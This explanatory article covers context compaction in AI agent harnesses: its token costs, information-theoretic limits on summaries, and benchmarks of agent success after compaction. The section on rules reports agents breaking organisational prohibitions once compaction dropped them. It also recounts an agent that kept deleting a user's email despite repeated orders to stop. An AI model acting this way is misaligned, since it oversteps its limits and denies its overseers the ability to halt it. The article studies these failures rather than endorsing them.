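The example also assumes that a token costs the same in a long request as in a short one, which is true for Fable 5.2. According to Anthropic's *Pricing*, Anthropic charges the same rate per token for a 900,000-token request as for a 9,000-token one on Claude models from version 4.6 on. In 2025, it still charged twice the usual price for every input token in a Claude Sonnet 4.5 request that exceeded 200,000 tokens.

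Some models still cost more to use above a certain prompt length. OpenAI adds a surcharge to GPT-6.2 requests above 272,000 tokens. Claude Haiku 5.5, a small, cheap model newer than Anthropic's general rule, costs five times as much for prompts over 100,000 tokens. On these models, a harness can save money by compacting just before the session reaches the limit, even if the window has plenty of room.

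### The cheapest point to compact

Compacting more often keeps the history shorter but requires more summaries. A short calculation shows where the two costs balance. Let *T* be the length that triggers compaction, *s* the length afterwards, *c* the price of one cached token and *K* the cost of one compaction. Between compactions, the average history is (*T* + *s*)/2 tokens long, and it takes (*T* − *s*)/*g* turns to reach the trigger again. The cost per turn is therefore

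*c*(*T* + *s*)/2 + *Kg*/(*T* − *s*)

and it is lowest when

*T* = *s* + √(2*Kg*/*c*)

In the example, *K* is about $1, *g* is 1,000 tokens and *c* is $0.0000002. The square root comes to 100,000, so the cheapest trigger is 120,000 tokens. Over 800 turns, rereading and summarising would cost about $18 with this trigger, compared with $21 at 200,000 tokens. That small saving would require seven compactions instead of four, each of which could lose a rule. If the agent also spends $1.40 rereading files after every compaction, the cheapest trigger rises to about 175,000 tokens. Anthropic's default of 150,000 and Claude Code's 167,000 fall between these two results, though the companies may have chosen them for other reasons.

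These results depend heavily on the price of cached reading. If Fable 5.2 charged the usual tenth of the input price, or $0.80 per million tokens, the first result would be 70,000 tokens instead of 120,000. Cheaper caching makes it affordable to leave more of the history in place. Context rot can still be a reason to compact earlier than cost alone would justify.

### Why later compactions start from earlier summaries

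Most harnesses save the full transcript, so in principle they could write each new summary from the original history. Tirmazi and colleagues estimate the cost of doing this for every query. Their example has an 800,000-token history and a 100,000-token summary. At Claude Fable 5's prices of $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, reading the history costs $8 and writing the summary costs $5, for a total of $13. At about 65 tokens per second, writing the summary takes about 26 minutes.

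Both figures depend on the length of the summary, and 100,000 tokens is far more than a coding agent normally writes. A summary of 20,000 tokens would take about five minutes, but even that wait before every answer would make an agent very slow to use. Anthropic has since lowered its prices, and with Fable 5.2 and a warm cache, the original example would cost $4.16, nearly all of it for output.

A harness could instead go back to the full transcript only when it compacts. In the 800-turn session, the second, third and fourth summaries would then cover 380,000, 560,000 and 740,000 tokens. The original text would have left the cache by then, so reading it would cost about $13 in total. Rereading and summarising would come to about $34, still well below the $64 of rereading in the uncompacted session. Cost alone therefore doesn't rule this out, but the whole transcript would have to fit in the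 window, and the model would face all the problems of long contexts when summarising it.

The agents that Tirmazi and colleagues examined do neither of these things. Each new summary covers the previous one plus the work done since. If every compaction shortened everything to a tenth of its length, the first 200,000 tokens of the session would take up 20,000 tokens after one compaction, 2,000 after two, 200 after three and 20 after four. A good summary doesn't shorten everything equally, since the model can copy an important rule forward. But it has to do so at every compaction, because a rule that one summary omits is missing from the input to all later ones. Codex warns users after a compaction that long threads and repeated compactions can make the model less accurate.

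### How long a compaction takes

In most agents, work stops while the model writes the summary. With a warm cache, reading the history is fast and most of the delay comes from writing. At 65 tokens per second, a summary of 3,000 tokens takes about 46 seconds.

Cim, Topcu and colleagues (2026) measured the delay with open models on their own servers in *Parallel Context Compaction for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Serving*. The models read a series of short documents and answered questions about each one, and the harness compacted the history whenever it reached a set threshold. The table shows how often compaction occurred in a run and how much of the total time it took.

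| Threshold (tokens) | Compactions per run | Share of time, gpt-oss-20B | Share of time, Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16K | 15 | 51.3% | 62.4% |
| 32K | 7 | 28.2% | 53.6% |
| 64K | 3 | 14.5% | 24.4% |
| 96K | 2 | 8.6% | 14.5% |

These models only read and answered. A coding agent also waits for tests and other commands, so compaction probably takes up a smaller share of its time. Coding agents also compact less often, since most have a much higher threshold for compaction. Fewer than one in ten of the sessions that Zhu and colleagues recorded had any compaction.

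The summaries grew much more slowly than the histories. Averaged over four models, an input of 2K tokens produced a summary of 981 tokens, and one of 96K produced 3,015, so the summary fell from 48% of the input's length to 3%. At least one of the four models adjusted length when instructed. On question-answering histories of 96K tokens, gpt-oss-120B's summaries were about five times as long when the prompt asked for a very detailed summary as when it asked for a concise one. Cim and colleagues' conclusion that models largely ignore instructions about length is therefore too strong for that model. Length also varied by chance when a model summarised the same 96K-token history ten times, with a standard deviation between 43% and 172% of the average length, depending on the model. This makes the cost and delay of any single compaction hard to predict.

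The team then tried to save time by summarising several parts of the history at once. A 96K-token history split into 4K blocks produces 24 simultaneous requests. Each request contains the history up to the end of its block, with markers around the part to summarise, so the model can use what came earlier and the server can reuse much of its cached work. The harness then joins the 24 summaries in order. Because the requests overlap, they total 1.2 million input tokens, which would cost only about $0.24 if Fable 5.2 read them all from its cache.

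The parallel method saved time in some tests but not others. With Llama 3.3 70B on questions about Wikipedia passages, both methods wrote roughly 8,400 tokens of summary, and working in parallel shortened the run from 374 seconds to 267. With gpt-oss-20B, the parallel method wrote almost seven times as much, and the run took 105 seconds instead of 87. On questions about long conversations, blocks of 4K tokens saved a lot of time for gpt-oss-120B but little or none for the other three models. The longer summaries preserved more of what the models needed to answer questions, and accuracy rose as the blocks got smaller. The method seems better at producing fuller summaries in about the same time than at reliably speeding up compaction.

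Another way to avoid the wait is to summarise in the background, as Anthropic's newer service allows. The agent keeps working from the old history and switches to the summary when it arrives. The summary doesn't cover the turns completed in the meantime, so the harness appends them word for word. The harness also has to start summarising early enough that the window doesn't fill before the summary is ready.

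## How much a summary of fixed length can preserve

A short summary can't hold everything in a long history, however well compaction is timed. *You don't need long context* (Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with an agent that has a tool for tossing a coin. After ten tosses, its history could be any of 2¹⁰ = 1,024 sequences of heads and tails. If the summary has room for nine bits, or nine yes-or-no choices, only 512 different summaries exist, so at least two of the sequences must share one. Those two sequences differ somewhere, say in the fourth toss. When the user asks how the fourth toss came out, the model has the same summary and the same question in both cases, so nothing in its input shows which answer is right.

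Chai and colleagues make the same argument about any compaction that loses information. Two different histories can have the same compacted version, and no model given only that version can reliably answer a question that depends on how the histories differ.

Real summaries have room for far more than nine bits. With a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens, each token can carry at most 17.6 bits, so a 3,000-token summary could hold up to about 53,000 bits and a 200,000-token history up to about 3.5 million. Ordinary prose holds much less, because most sequences of tokens make no sense. Since a history can hold far more than its summary, many histories share each summary, but this matters only if the agent later needs to tell them apart. Tirmazi and colleagues therefore ask how long a summary must be to answer a given set of questions.

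### Keeping a subset or writing a new text

Their theory treats a history as a set of separate items, such as instructions, error messages and design decisions. It describes compaction as a game against an opponent, who stands for whatever the agent will need to know later. The selection game has three steps:

1. The opponent fixes the items and the size of each.
2. The selector keeps some of the items, up to a total size called the budget.
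3. A question arrives. The selector gets a score between 0 and 1, depending on how well the kept items answer it, and the error is 1 minus the score.

The generation game allows any message that fits the budget, including new wording, abbreviations and codes. A condenser writes the message, and an interpreter answers the question from the message alone. In a coding agent, the condenser is the model call that writes the summary, and the interpreter is the later call that reads it. Some agents combine selection and generation, as Claude Code does when it clears old tool results before summarising. Generation never needs a larger budget than selection, because a list of the selected items is also a valid message.

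Both games are hard because the question comes after the summary is written. If the question were fixed in advance as the result of the fourth toss, a summary of 1,000 tosses would need only one bit. Without the question, it needs all 1,000. In *What to Keep, What to Forget*, a survey of compaction methods, Colaco and Lahjouji (2026) estimate that a summary written without the question needs extra bits, roughly as many as it takes to specify the question. Here that would be about 10 extra bits, but the summary actually needs 999, so the estimate can be far too low.

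They also give a lower bound on the error rate:

error ≥ (*h* − *B* − 1) / log₂ *A*

where *h* is the uncertainty about the answer in bits, *B* is the size of the summary and *A* is the number of possible answers. If the user asks for all 1,000 tosses in order and the summary holds 500 bits, the model must fail at least 49.9% of the time. For a yes-or-no question, though, *h* is at most 1, so the bound is never above zero and rules nothing out. Many of the questions an agent faces are of this kind, such as whether it may edit a certain file.

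### The summary as a one-way message

Communication complexity is a branch of computer science that studies how many bits people must exchange to answer a question together, including a yes-or-no question. *Communication Complexity (for Algorithm Designers)* (Roughgarden, 2015) describes a one-way version in which Alice and Bob each hold data that the other can't see. Alice sends Bob a single message, and Bob has to answer a question about both sets of data. The question's one-way communication complexity is the shortest message length that is enough even for the hardest data.

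That length depends heavily on the question. Suppose Alice and Bob each hold a row of 1,000 zeros and ones.

- If the question is whether the two rows together contain an even number of ones, Alice only has to send one bit, which says whether her own number is even.
- If the question is whether there is any position where both rows have a one, she needs 1,000 bits. With 999, two of her possible rows would share a message. They differ at some position, and Bob's row might have its only one there.

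Computer scientists call the second question disjointness. Even if Bob is allowed to be wrong a third of the time, the message has to grow in proportion to the length of the rows.

The main theorem of Tirmazi and colleagues is that the smallest budget for a generation game equals the one-way communication complexity of the matching problem at the same error rate. The proof is short because the two problems differ only in their names. Alice holds the history and writes a message, as the condenser does, and Bob holds the question and answers it from her message, as the interpreter does. Any compaction method is therefore also a plan for Alice and Bob, and any plan of theirs is a compaction method, with the same message length and the same mistakes, so both problems need the same minimum number of bits. When a method makes random choices, the same reasoning applies to each possible outcome of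 those choices.

The theorem is useful mainly because it lets researchers apply decades of existing results to compaction. Roughgarden's notes use the same idea for programs that read a long stream of data with little memory, where the memory's contents partway through the stream serve as Alice's message.

A lower bound obtained this way applies to every model, however capable, because no reader can recover information that the message doesn't contain. An upper bound is less useful to a developer because it shows only that some short message would be enough, and a language model may be unable to write or decode that message. The theorem also doesn't cover an opponent who reads the summary before choosing the question, such as an attacker looking for a rule that the summary left out.

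### When new text needs less room than a subset

Suppose a project has 1,024 files, and the agent will later have to say exactly which ones it changed. A free message can be a checklist with one bit per file, which takes 1,024 bits. A selector can keep only the names of changed files, and each name takes at least 10 bits, since 2¹⁰ = 1,024.

The selector can't save space by leaving names out. Every possible set of changed files needs its own kept subset, or the interpreter would confuse two of them. There are exactly as many subsets as sets of changed files, so the selector has to use every subset, including the complete list of names. It can keep the complete list only if the agent changed every file, and then the names take 10,240 bits. In general, the selector needs *n* log₂ *n* bits, compared with *n* for the free message.

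Most of this tenfold advantage disappears when the agent changes only a few files. The names of 20 files take 200 bits, compared with 1,024 for the checklist. The most compact code for choosing 20 files out of 1,024 takes about 139 bits, so it would shorten the list of names by at most 30%. A list of 20 names would also be much easier for a language model to read than a row of 1,024 zeros and ones.

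### Which packages does the project use?

Tirmazi and colleagues apply the theorem to a more realistic case. An agent scans a project and notes which third-party packages it uses. After a compaction, the user lists packages with known security flaws and asks whether the project uses any of them. This is the disjointness question, with the project's packages as Alice's data and the user's list as Bob's.

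The user's list might contain only one package, which could be any package. To be right every time, the model must therefore be able to tell from the summary whether any given package is in the project. It could then reconstruct the project's whole list by checking every package, so the summary must in effect contain that list.

For a project that uses 500 packages out of about a million, the exact list takes at least 6,200 bits. Numbering every package and storing 500 numbers of 20 bits each would take 10,000 bits. A more efficient code can therefore save some space, but no summary much shorter than the list can preserve it exactly.

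Accepting a few mistakes saves little space if the record must be reliable for a whole list of packages. Suppose a compact record wrongly lists 1% of absent packages as present. If the user's list has 100 packages and the project uses none of them, the record still produces at least one false alarm about 63% of the time, since 0.99¹⁰⁰ is 0.37. Reducing that chance to 1% requires an error rate of about 0.01% per package, and at that rate the record is hardly smaller than the exact list.

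Storing the list seems feasible in this example, although the paper says it may not be for large repositories. At eight tokens per name and version, 500 packages take up 4,000 tokens, which fits in the 20,000 that Claude Code reserves for a summary. Most projects also keep their dependencies in a file that the agent can read again. However, the summary could replace the list with a phrase such as "uses common web packages", and the model could then answer from that phrase without checking.

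### 15,000 web addresses

The team also measured how far Anthropic's compaction service, used with Claude Opus 4.8, falls short of the theoretical limit. They put 15,000 web addresses, about 500,000 tokens, into the context from a public collection of malicious and ordinary links. The summarising prompt said that later questions would only ask whether a given address had been on the list, and told the model to use whatever representation would give the fewest wrong answers.

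After compaction, the team asked 200 questions, half about listed addresses and half about other addresses from the same collection. They sent each question in a separate request, with only the summary as context. They did this three times with different samples.

For comparison, they calculated how well a Bloom filter of the same size would do. A Bloom filter is a compact record of which items belong to a set. It starts as a row of bits, all zero. To add an item, a program runs it through several hash functions, which are fixed formulas that each turn text into a position in the row. The program then sets the bits at those positions to one. To test an item, it checks the bits at that item's positions. The item was never added if any of them is zero, and probably was if all are one.

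In a row of ten bits, for example, adding address A might set positions 2 and 7 to one, and adding address B might set positions 4 and 7. Address C maps to positions 2 and 9. Position 9 is still zero, so C is not in the set. Address D maps to positions 2 and 4, which A and B have already set to one, so the filter wrongly reports D as present. A filter can make this kind of mistake, but it never misses an item that was added.

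The size depends on how many false positives are acceptable, and not on the length of the items. For a false-positive rate ε, the filter needs about

1.44 × log₂(1/ε)

bits per item. Half the questions in the experiment concern listed addresses, which the filter always gets right, so a total error of 1% allows it a false-positive rate of 2%. That takes 8.1 bits per address, or about 122,000 bits for all 15,000. This is 15 kilobytes, compared with 910 for the full list. (A false-positive rate of 1% would take about 144,000 bits.)

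The table gives the measured results, followed by the calculated ones for two filters.

| Record | Size (bits) | Listed addresses missed | Unlisted addresses accepted | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary, run 1 | 14,300 | 97% | 4% | 50.5% |
| Summary, run 2 | 13,600 | 79% | 28% | 53.5% |
| Summary, run 3 | 14,800 | 63% | 48% | 55.5% |
| Full list, no compaction | 7,280,000 | 4% | 0% | 2% |
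| Bloom filter | 14,300 | 0% | 63% | 32% |
| Bloom filter | 122,000 | 0% | 2% | 1% |

Guessing would give an error of 50%, and with 200 questions chance alone moves the result by about 3.5 points, so the model did no better with the summaries than it would have by guessing. In every run, it accepted unlisted addresses slightly more often than listed ones. The same model made few mistakes in the control run, where it had the full list, so the loss happened during compaction.

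The summaries explain the result. They describe the kinds of address on the list, such as fake PayPal pages, malware files, genealogy sites and pages about hockey in Montreal, but the unlisted addresses came from the same collection and fit the description equally well. In one summary, the model wrote that it would have to guess based on whether an address looked like the others.

A Bloom filter isn't the best possible record. For an arbitrary list, a record of 14,300 bits that never misses a listed address must have a total error of at least 26%. Guo and Li (2026), in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, derived the minimum for records that may make both kinds of mistake. If such a record accepts a share *p* of listed items and a share *q* of unlisted ones, it needs at least

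*p* log₂(*p*/*q*) + (1 − *p*) log₂((1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*))

bits per item, provided the list is a tiny part of all possible items. With 14,300 bits, the lowest total error is about 22%, when the record accepts roughly 85% of listed addresses and 30% of unlisted ones. A good compaction method might do better still, because real web addresses share domains and other patterns.

Guo and Li, who studied facts stored in a model's weights, found that when memory is limited, the best strategy under the usual training objective is to recognise every true fact and also accept some false ones. This is one explanation for confident errors. In the web-address experiment, the summaries mostly led the model to make the opposite mistake, and it rejected most of the listed addresses in all three runs.

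### What the experiment leaves open

To build the 122,000-bit filter without running a program, a language model would have to compute about 90,000 hash values correctly. An ordinary program can do this in moments, and Tirmazi and colleagues suggest giving the agent a tool that maintains such a record outside the context. They don't know whether a model could reliably decode a filter placed in its context.

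The summaries were also very short, at about 1,800 characters each, although the prompt set no limit. Their retention ratio was about 0.2%, compared with 2–3% in Anthropic's example of a compacted session. Longer summaries would have helped little if the model had used the extra space to copy addresses. A 20,000-token summary has room for about 600 addresses, or 4% of the list, which would reduce the error only from 50% to 48%.

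The experiment covers one service, one model and one prompt, and the team presents it as a snapshot. The task is also unusually hard for a prose summary, because a good summary describes what many items have in common, while these questions depended entirely on how the items differed. In most coding sessions, much of the history is redundant. Ten test reports that show the same failure can become one sentence without any loss that matters. Colaco and Lahjouji note that methods for shortening prompts routinely make them about 20 times shorter, and that no theory yet predicts how far a history can shrink for a given task.

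Real questions are also partly predictable. Suppose a session contains 1,000 facts, but 95% of later questions concern 20 of them. A summary with those 20 facts answers at least 95% of the questions. An opponent who knows how the method chooses facts could still always ask about one of the other 980. The theorem covers both cases, but when people know roughly what the agent will need, the summary can be far shorter than the worst case suggests.

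Capacity therefore doesn't explain the most worrying losses. The rule against editing generated files takes only a few words, which fit easily in a summary of 3,000 tokens. More than a third of such prohibitions disappeared from the summaries that Salle and colleagues checked, probably because of the choice of what to include. No prompt or model can fit 1,000 coin tosses into 999 bits, but a better prompt or model can improve that choice.

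The limit also applies only if the agent has nothing but the summary. Belcak and colleagues solve the problem in their coin example by keeping a complete record of the session and giving the agent a tool to search it. Similarly, an agent that had saved the list of web addresses to a file could check any address with one command. The team also found that frequent compaction reduced accuracy only slightly on six benchmarks of long tasks, even without such a record. Those tasks evidently required much less of the history than the coin example does.

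All of this concerns a single compaction, and Tirmazi and colleagues leave open how quickly errors build up over several. In a small test by Colaco and Lahjouji, a model with 1.5 billion weights read a long document containing twelve facts and repeatedly replaced its notes with a new summary. At the end it recalled 33% of the facts when it had compacted most often, and up to 56% when it had compacted less often. When it could look up the original passages instead, it recalled about 95%.

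## What compaction does to the rest of the task

Recalling facts is a stricter test than most work requires. A more practical test is whether the agent can still finish its task after a compaction. That depends on both what the summary kept and what the agent can find again.

### 200 tasks interrupted partway

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CompAct-Bench*, tested this on 200 tasks that an agent had already shown it could do. Of these, 79 are search tasks, obscure questions that take many web searches to answer. Another 96 are coding tasks, which ask for fixes to real open-source projects, and 25 are workspace tasks from an internal suite that involve files and office tools. Each test works like this:

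1. An agent attempts the task three times. The team keeps the task only if all three attempts succeed, and records one of them.
2. The team cuts the recorded run after 25%, 50% or 75% of its actions. Each task gets one cut.
3. The model under test compacts the history before the cut to about 10% of its length. The system prompt and the task instructions stay word for word.
4. The agent resumes from the cut, with the files as they were at that point. It may take only as many further actions as the recorded run took, so if that run had 30 actions and the cut comes after 22, it gets eight.
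5. The team repeats this continuation three times with the same summary and averages the results.

The same agent does all the work within each type of task (Claude Opus 4.8 for search and coding, GPT-5.5 Codex for workspace), so the models differ only in the summaries they write. The table shows the percentage of continuations that succeeded.

| Model that wrote the summary | Search | Coding | Workspace | All tasks |
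|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 62.0 | 81.2 | 40.0 | 68.5 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 57.0 | 75.0 | 56.0 | 65.5 |
| Kimi K3 | 50.6 | 79.2 | 32.0 | 62.0 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 51.9 | 76.0 | 20.0 | 59.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 44.3 | 72.4 | 44.0 | 57.8 |
| HY3 | 44.3 | 72.9 | 40.0 | 57.5 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 39.2 | 76.0 | 40.0 | 57.0 |
| Qwen 3.8 Flash | 34.2 | 77.1 | 32.0 | 54.5 |
| GLM 5.2 | 32.9 | 75.0 | 24.0 | 52.0 |
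| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 39.2 | 70.8 | 16.0 | 51.5 |
| Qwen 3.7 Plus | 31.6 | 66.7 | 32.0 | 48.5 |
| Doubao Seed 2.1 Pro | 31.6 | 67.7 | 8.0 | 46.0 |
| Average | 43.2 | 74.2 | 32.0 | 56.7 |

The order at the top is uncertain because the 95% interval for Claude Opus 5, 62.0 to 74.5, includes the scores of the next two models. The workspace column is even less certain because each of its 25 tasks is worth four points.

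### Why a late cut hurts searching but not coding

The later compaction happened, the worse the agent did on search tasks and the better it did on coding tasks. The history to compact grew in both cases, so its length can't explain the difference. To find out what the summaries contributed, the team also ran continuations in which the agent had the task instructions and the files but no history or summary.

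| Cut | Search, no history | Search, with summary | Coding, no history | Coding, with summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 26.9% | 52.9% | 66.7% | 64.0% |
| 50% | 15.4% | 42.6% | 58.1% | 72.7% |
| 75% | 7.4% | 34.6% | 71.9% | 86.1% |

In coding tasks, the agent's work stays in the repository. The agent had edited at least one file in 30% of the tasks by the first cut and in 88% by the last. When the team also discarded those edits and started the agent from the original repository with the same number of actions, it solved 48.5% of the tasks at the first cut and 15.6% at the last. So at the last cut, keeping the edited files raised the solve rate by 56 points, and adding the summary raised it by another 14.

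At the first coding cut, the summary added nothing, since the difference of 2.7 points amounts to about one task in 33. By then the agent has mostly read files, which it can read again, and a summary a tenth the length of the history, which averages 2,300 tokens, has room for only a few sentences.

The web doesn't keep a record of which leads an agent has ruled out, so a search agent depends much more on its summary. Summaries added 26 or 27 points to the success rate at every cut. The success rate without a summary was lower at later cuts, because an agent that loses its notes after three quarters of the work has only a quarter of its actions left to start over.

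Coding work is just as fragile before the agent has saved any of it. In one task, the agent had to fix a bug in the mathematics library SymPy. After 22 actions, it had found the cause and a function that would fix it, but had not changed any code. Four of the eight summaries that named the function led to a fix in the eight remaining actions, while none of the four that left it out did.

### Facts left out and guesses recorded as facts

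Chen and colleagues had GPT-5.6-Sol list what the agent needed to know at each cut and check the summaries against the list. There were about 28 items per task, of which the summaries preserved 69.1%, left out 25.3% and distorted 5.6%.

When a summary leaves something out, the agent usually repeats work. Among failed continuations, the agent repeated finished work 18 percentage points more often when its summary lacked an important fact. In more than 90% of all failures, the agent ran out of actions.

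The paper illustrates this with a question about a yacht that a seabird attacked in 2014. The search results before the cut contained the right name, *Seeker 1*, twice, among spam pages that mostly gave an invented one. Nine of the twelve summaries left out the right name, and the other three dismissed it as spam. Every continuation had three actions left, and all of them failed. The original agent hadn't followed up the name either, but it found the answer in a birdwatching magazine just within the same three actions, so the tight limit may have mattered as much as the omission.

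A distorted summary can lead the agent to stop early with a wrong answer. Another question is about a girls' school that merged with a boys' school in the 1990s to form a school with a Latin name. Just before the cut, the agent had found Emmanuel College in Australia, which matches the merger but has a Hebrew name. One summary listed it under the heading "Answer Identified", and the agent submitted the wrong school after two actions. The original agent moved on and found the right school 31 actions later.

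A summary can also keep a fact but lose the conclusion drawn from it. In a search for a medical article with seven authors, the agent had ruled out a candidate because it had eight. All twelve summaries mentioned the eight authors. Three recorded that the article was ruled out and one only noted the mismatch, and all four led to the right answer. The other eight left open whether the article was ruled out, and five of the agents continuing from them used up all 39 remaining actions, spending much of that time rechecking the same article or its authors. A test that counted preserved facts would have given all twelve summaries about the same score.

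The error statistics cover only failed continuations, so they don't show how often an agent succeeded despite the same errors. Early wrong answers account for only about 8% of failures in search and coding and 2% in workspace tasks, so omissions and wasted actions are a much larger problem on this benchmark.

### How much of the loss compaction causes

Compaction doesn't account for all of the 43% of tasks that fail. Some would also fail if the agent resumed from the cut with its full history and the same action limit, but the benchmark has no such control to measure how many. The number of actions an agent takes usually varies between runs, so if the recorded run is typical, perhaps close to half of new continuations would need more actions than it did, even with nothing forgotten. The 86.1% at the last coding cut suggests that this effect is weaker in coding, but successful coding continuations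 still used a median of 86% of the actions allowed, so they typically had few to spare.

Choosing tasks that the agent solved in all three runs still leaves some unreliable ones. A task with a 90% success rate passes that filter 73% of the time, and would still fail a fourth run 10% of the time. This effect probably accounts for only a few points.

The compression is harsher than the 10% retention rate suggests. Anthropic's example retains only 2–3%, but a whole coding run here averages 8,800 tokens, which no ordinary harness would compact, and the summary of an early coding history has only about 230 tokens. The models also shortened their summaries over several rounds to reach the target length, often seeing only their latest draft, so many of the results are summaries of summaries. Coding agents normally write a summary in one pass. These conditions have little effect on the comparison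 between models, since they were the same for every model.

*Adapting Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents with Counterfactual Continuations* (Min, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares compacted and uncompacted runs on other tasks. The tasks came from AppWorld (simulated apps), OfficeBench (office documents and email) and τ²-Bench Retail (customer service). GPT-5.6 Luna did each task three times with its full history and three times with its history compacted using the OpenClaw agent's standard summarising prompt.

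| Measure | AppWorld | OfficeBench | τ²-Bench Retail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average success, full history | 84.1% | 82.1% | 85.8% |
| Average success, compacted | 78.6% | 76.5% | 74.2% |
| Solved in all three runs, full history | 78.6% | 75.8% | 72.5% |
| Solved in all three runs, compacted | 68.5% | 65.3% | 55.0% |
| Steps per task, full history | 12.1 | 11.2 | 12.6 |
| Steps per task, compacted | 17.0 | 11.9 | 13.0 |

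Compaction lowered average success by 5 to 12 points, far less than 43 points. On AppWorld, the agent took 40% more steps, which this test allowed but CompAct-Bench would not have. Reliability fell more than average success. The agent became inconsistent on many tasks it used to solve every time, which a single test run can easily miss.

The same team then measured individual compactions. At 197 points where an AppWorld session had been compacted, they restored the state of the apps and let the agent continue nine times with the summary and nine times without it. Most compactions did little harm. With the summary, the agent needed more steps on average in 151 cases, but more than five extra in only 12. Its success rate fell in 47 cases, some of them no doubt by chance, and fell by more than half in only 11. Some sessions succeeded despite a compaction that lowered their chance of success,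 so a session's outcome is a poor guide to the quality of its summaries.

### Repeated compaction

CompAct-Bench compacts each history once, while a long session may go through many compactions. An earlier study by much the same team, *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents* (Min, Wu and colleagues, 2026), supports Codex's warning about such sessions. Success on 147 AppWorld tasks fell as the token limit shrank and compactions became more frequent, and it fell most on the tasks that took the most steps.

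This could happen because each summary blurs the history a little further, or because a longer session is more likely to include one bad compaction. The 197 measured cases favour the second explanation. Severe harm occurred in 11 of them (5.6%). If that rate held independently for every compaction, a session with four would have about a 21% chance of at least one such loss, and a session with ten about 44%. Min and colleagues also prove that a session's average loss equals the sum of the average losses at its individual compactions, when each is measured against continuing without further compaction. A developer can therefore work on the few bad compactions without improving every summary.

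Whether a compaction turns out badly depends partly on chance. When Cim and colleagues had four models summarise the same history ten times, the summaries differed in content as well as length. Their average similarity, where 1 means the same content, was between 0.65 and 0.83 for histories of 4K tokens and between 0.47 and 0.62 for 96K. CompAct-Bench uses only one summary per model and task, so its scores also depend partly on chance.

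The earlier study also compared an agent's next actions at 590 compaction points when it had the summary and when it had the original messages. With the summary, the first action caused an error in about 11 more runs per hundred. The agent also repeated earlier calls more often, especially from the second action on.

Forgetting doesn't explain all of compaction's effects. Min and colleagues resampled the last action of each compacted session, where the agent had originally ended its task. With the full history, the model ended the task 66.6% of the time. With a summary under the tightest limit, 2K tokens, it did so only 44.6% of the time and otherwise kept working. With just the most recent messages and no summary, the figure was 77.2%. The raw sequence of actions and results may make it clearer to a model where it is in the task than a summary does.

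In another test, the team compared the model's next actions with those it chose when it had the full history. Adding the latest messages word for word to the old summary brought its choices closer to that baseline than leaving the messages out. Merging them into a new summary achieved only about 40% of that improvement.

At limits of 4K to 16K tokens, deleting old messages without a summary worked about as well as summarising them. At 2K, however, the success rate was 72.8% with summaries and 42.2% with deletion. AppWorld favours deletion because an agent can query the apps again for almost anything it has lost, but an agent can't use an app to recover something the user said earlier in the session.

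### Rules and prohibitions

CompAct-Bench keeps the task instructions word for word, so it can't measure how often a summary loses them. *Governance Decay* (Shiyang Chen, 2026) measured this directly. In each test session, an agent receives a rule, such as never emailing anyone outside the company, and does some routine work. The harness then compacts the history, and the agent receives a new request for something the rule forbids. A program, rather than a model, checks the agent's next tool call for a violation.

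The study tested nine rules on seven models, with three runs of each combination. No model broke a rule while the full history still contained it. After one compaction, models broke the rule in 30% of runs. When they had never received the rule, they did the forbidden thing in 47% of runs, so one compaction removed about two thirds of the rule's effect. The rate after compaction varied widely between models. It was 59% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi K2.5, 19% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and zero for GLM-5.1.

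The violations depended on whether the summary had kept the rule. In a sample of 81 compacted sessions, the agent never broke the rule in the 18 where it survived, but broke it in 40% of the other 63. Chen also edited the summaries for GLM-5.1 by hand. The model broke the rule 60% of the time when the summary lacked it and never when it was restored. GLM-5.1's good record came from its summaries, not from greater caution as an agent. It broke the rules in 53% of runs when it used summaries by DeepSeek's model, while DeepSeek's model broke them in only 13% when it used summaries by GLM-5.1.

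Compaction weakened rules specific to one organisation the most. Violations rose by 50 points for rules such as a spending limit or a required server region, but by only 6 for rules against actions that models tend to refuse anyway, such as deleting a production database. An organisation's own rules exist only in the context, so training doesn't protect them as it does general norms. A rule in the system prompt, which the harness preserved, lost none of its effect, but violations rose by 50 points when the same rule was in a user's message.

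These rates are higher than an ordinary session would produce. Chen set a tight word limit on summaries to force hard choices, and violations fell from 28% to 7% when the limit rose from 15 words to 300. Every test also asked outright for the forbidden action and told the agent to answer with a single tool call, so it couldn't check with the user first. In most real sessions, a lost rule does no harm because nothing tests it. But longer summaries alone don't solve the problem, since Salle and colleagues found that prohibitions were also lost in real coding sessions.

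Repeated compaction makes the loss worse. Chen reports that violations rose from 0% before compaction to 78% after four rounds. That is higher than the 47% for models that had never received the rule, so this test probably used a more vulnerable mix of models and rules, and its result isn't directly comparable with the 30%. One would still expect violations to rise with each round. If a rule had an 80% chance of surviving each compaction, it would have only a 41% chance of surviving four.

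The best-known case outside the laboratory is Summer Yue's OpenClaw agent, which began deleting email after a compaction. Fortune (2026) covered the incident again in March, when speakers discussed it at the Mobile World Congress technology fair.

Accounts differ on how much the agent deleted. At the fair, the researcher Kate Crawford said it had deleted the entire inbox, while the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* describes an attempt to delete emails. A lost instruction also can't explain everything. The screenshots that Willison describes show Yue telling the agent to stop, three times within about two minutes, while it carries on. Those orders came after the compaction that Yue blames, so that compaction can't have removed them. Perhaps the harness didn't pass them to the model until the model had finished its current run of commands, but this isn't clear from the published accounts.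 The case shows that an agent can do real damage after losing an instruction, though Wang and colleagues' staged version is better evidence that compaction was the cause.

### Long runs that succeed

If a session had a 56.7% chance of still succeeding after each compaction, only about one session in ten would succeed after four. In practice agents do much better, for example on Belcak and colleagues' benchmarks of long tasks and in the 12-hour runs of *EdgeBench*. It is unclear, though, how many compactions the *EdgeBench* runs involved.

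Compaction can even shorten the rest of a task. The longest search task in CompAct-Bench had 145 actions and about 700,000 characters of history before the cut, and the agent had no candidate for the answer. When GPT-5.6-Sol compacted this history, it picked out an article in the old search results that the agent had never opened. The agent then confirmed the answer in three actions, while the original run had needed another 49. With most of the other summaries, the agent also reached the answer faster than it had with the original history, probably because they replaced pages of useless results with a short list of what it had tried.

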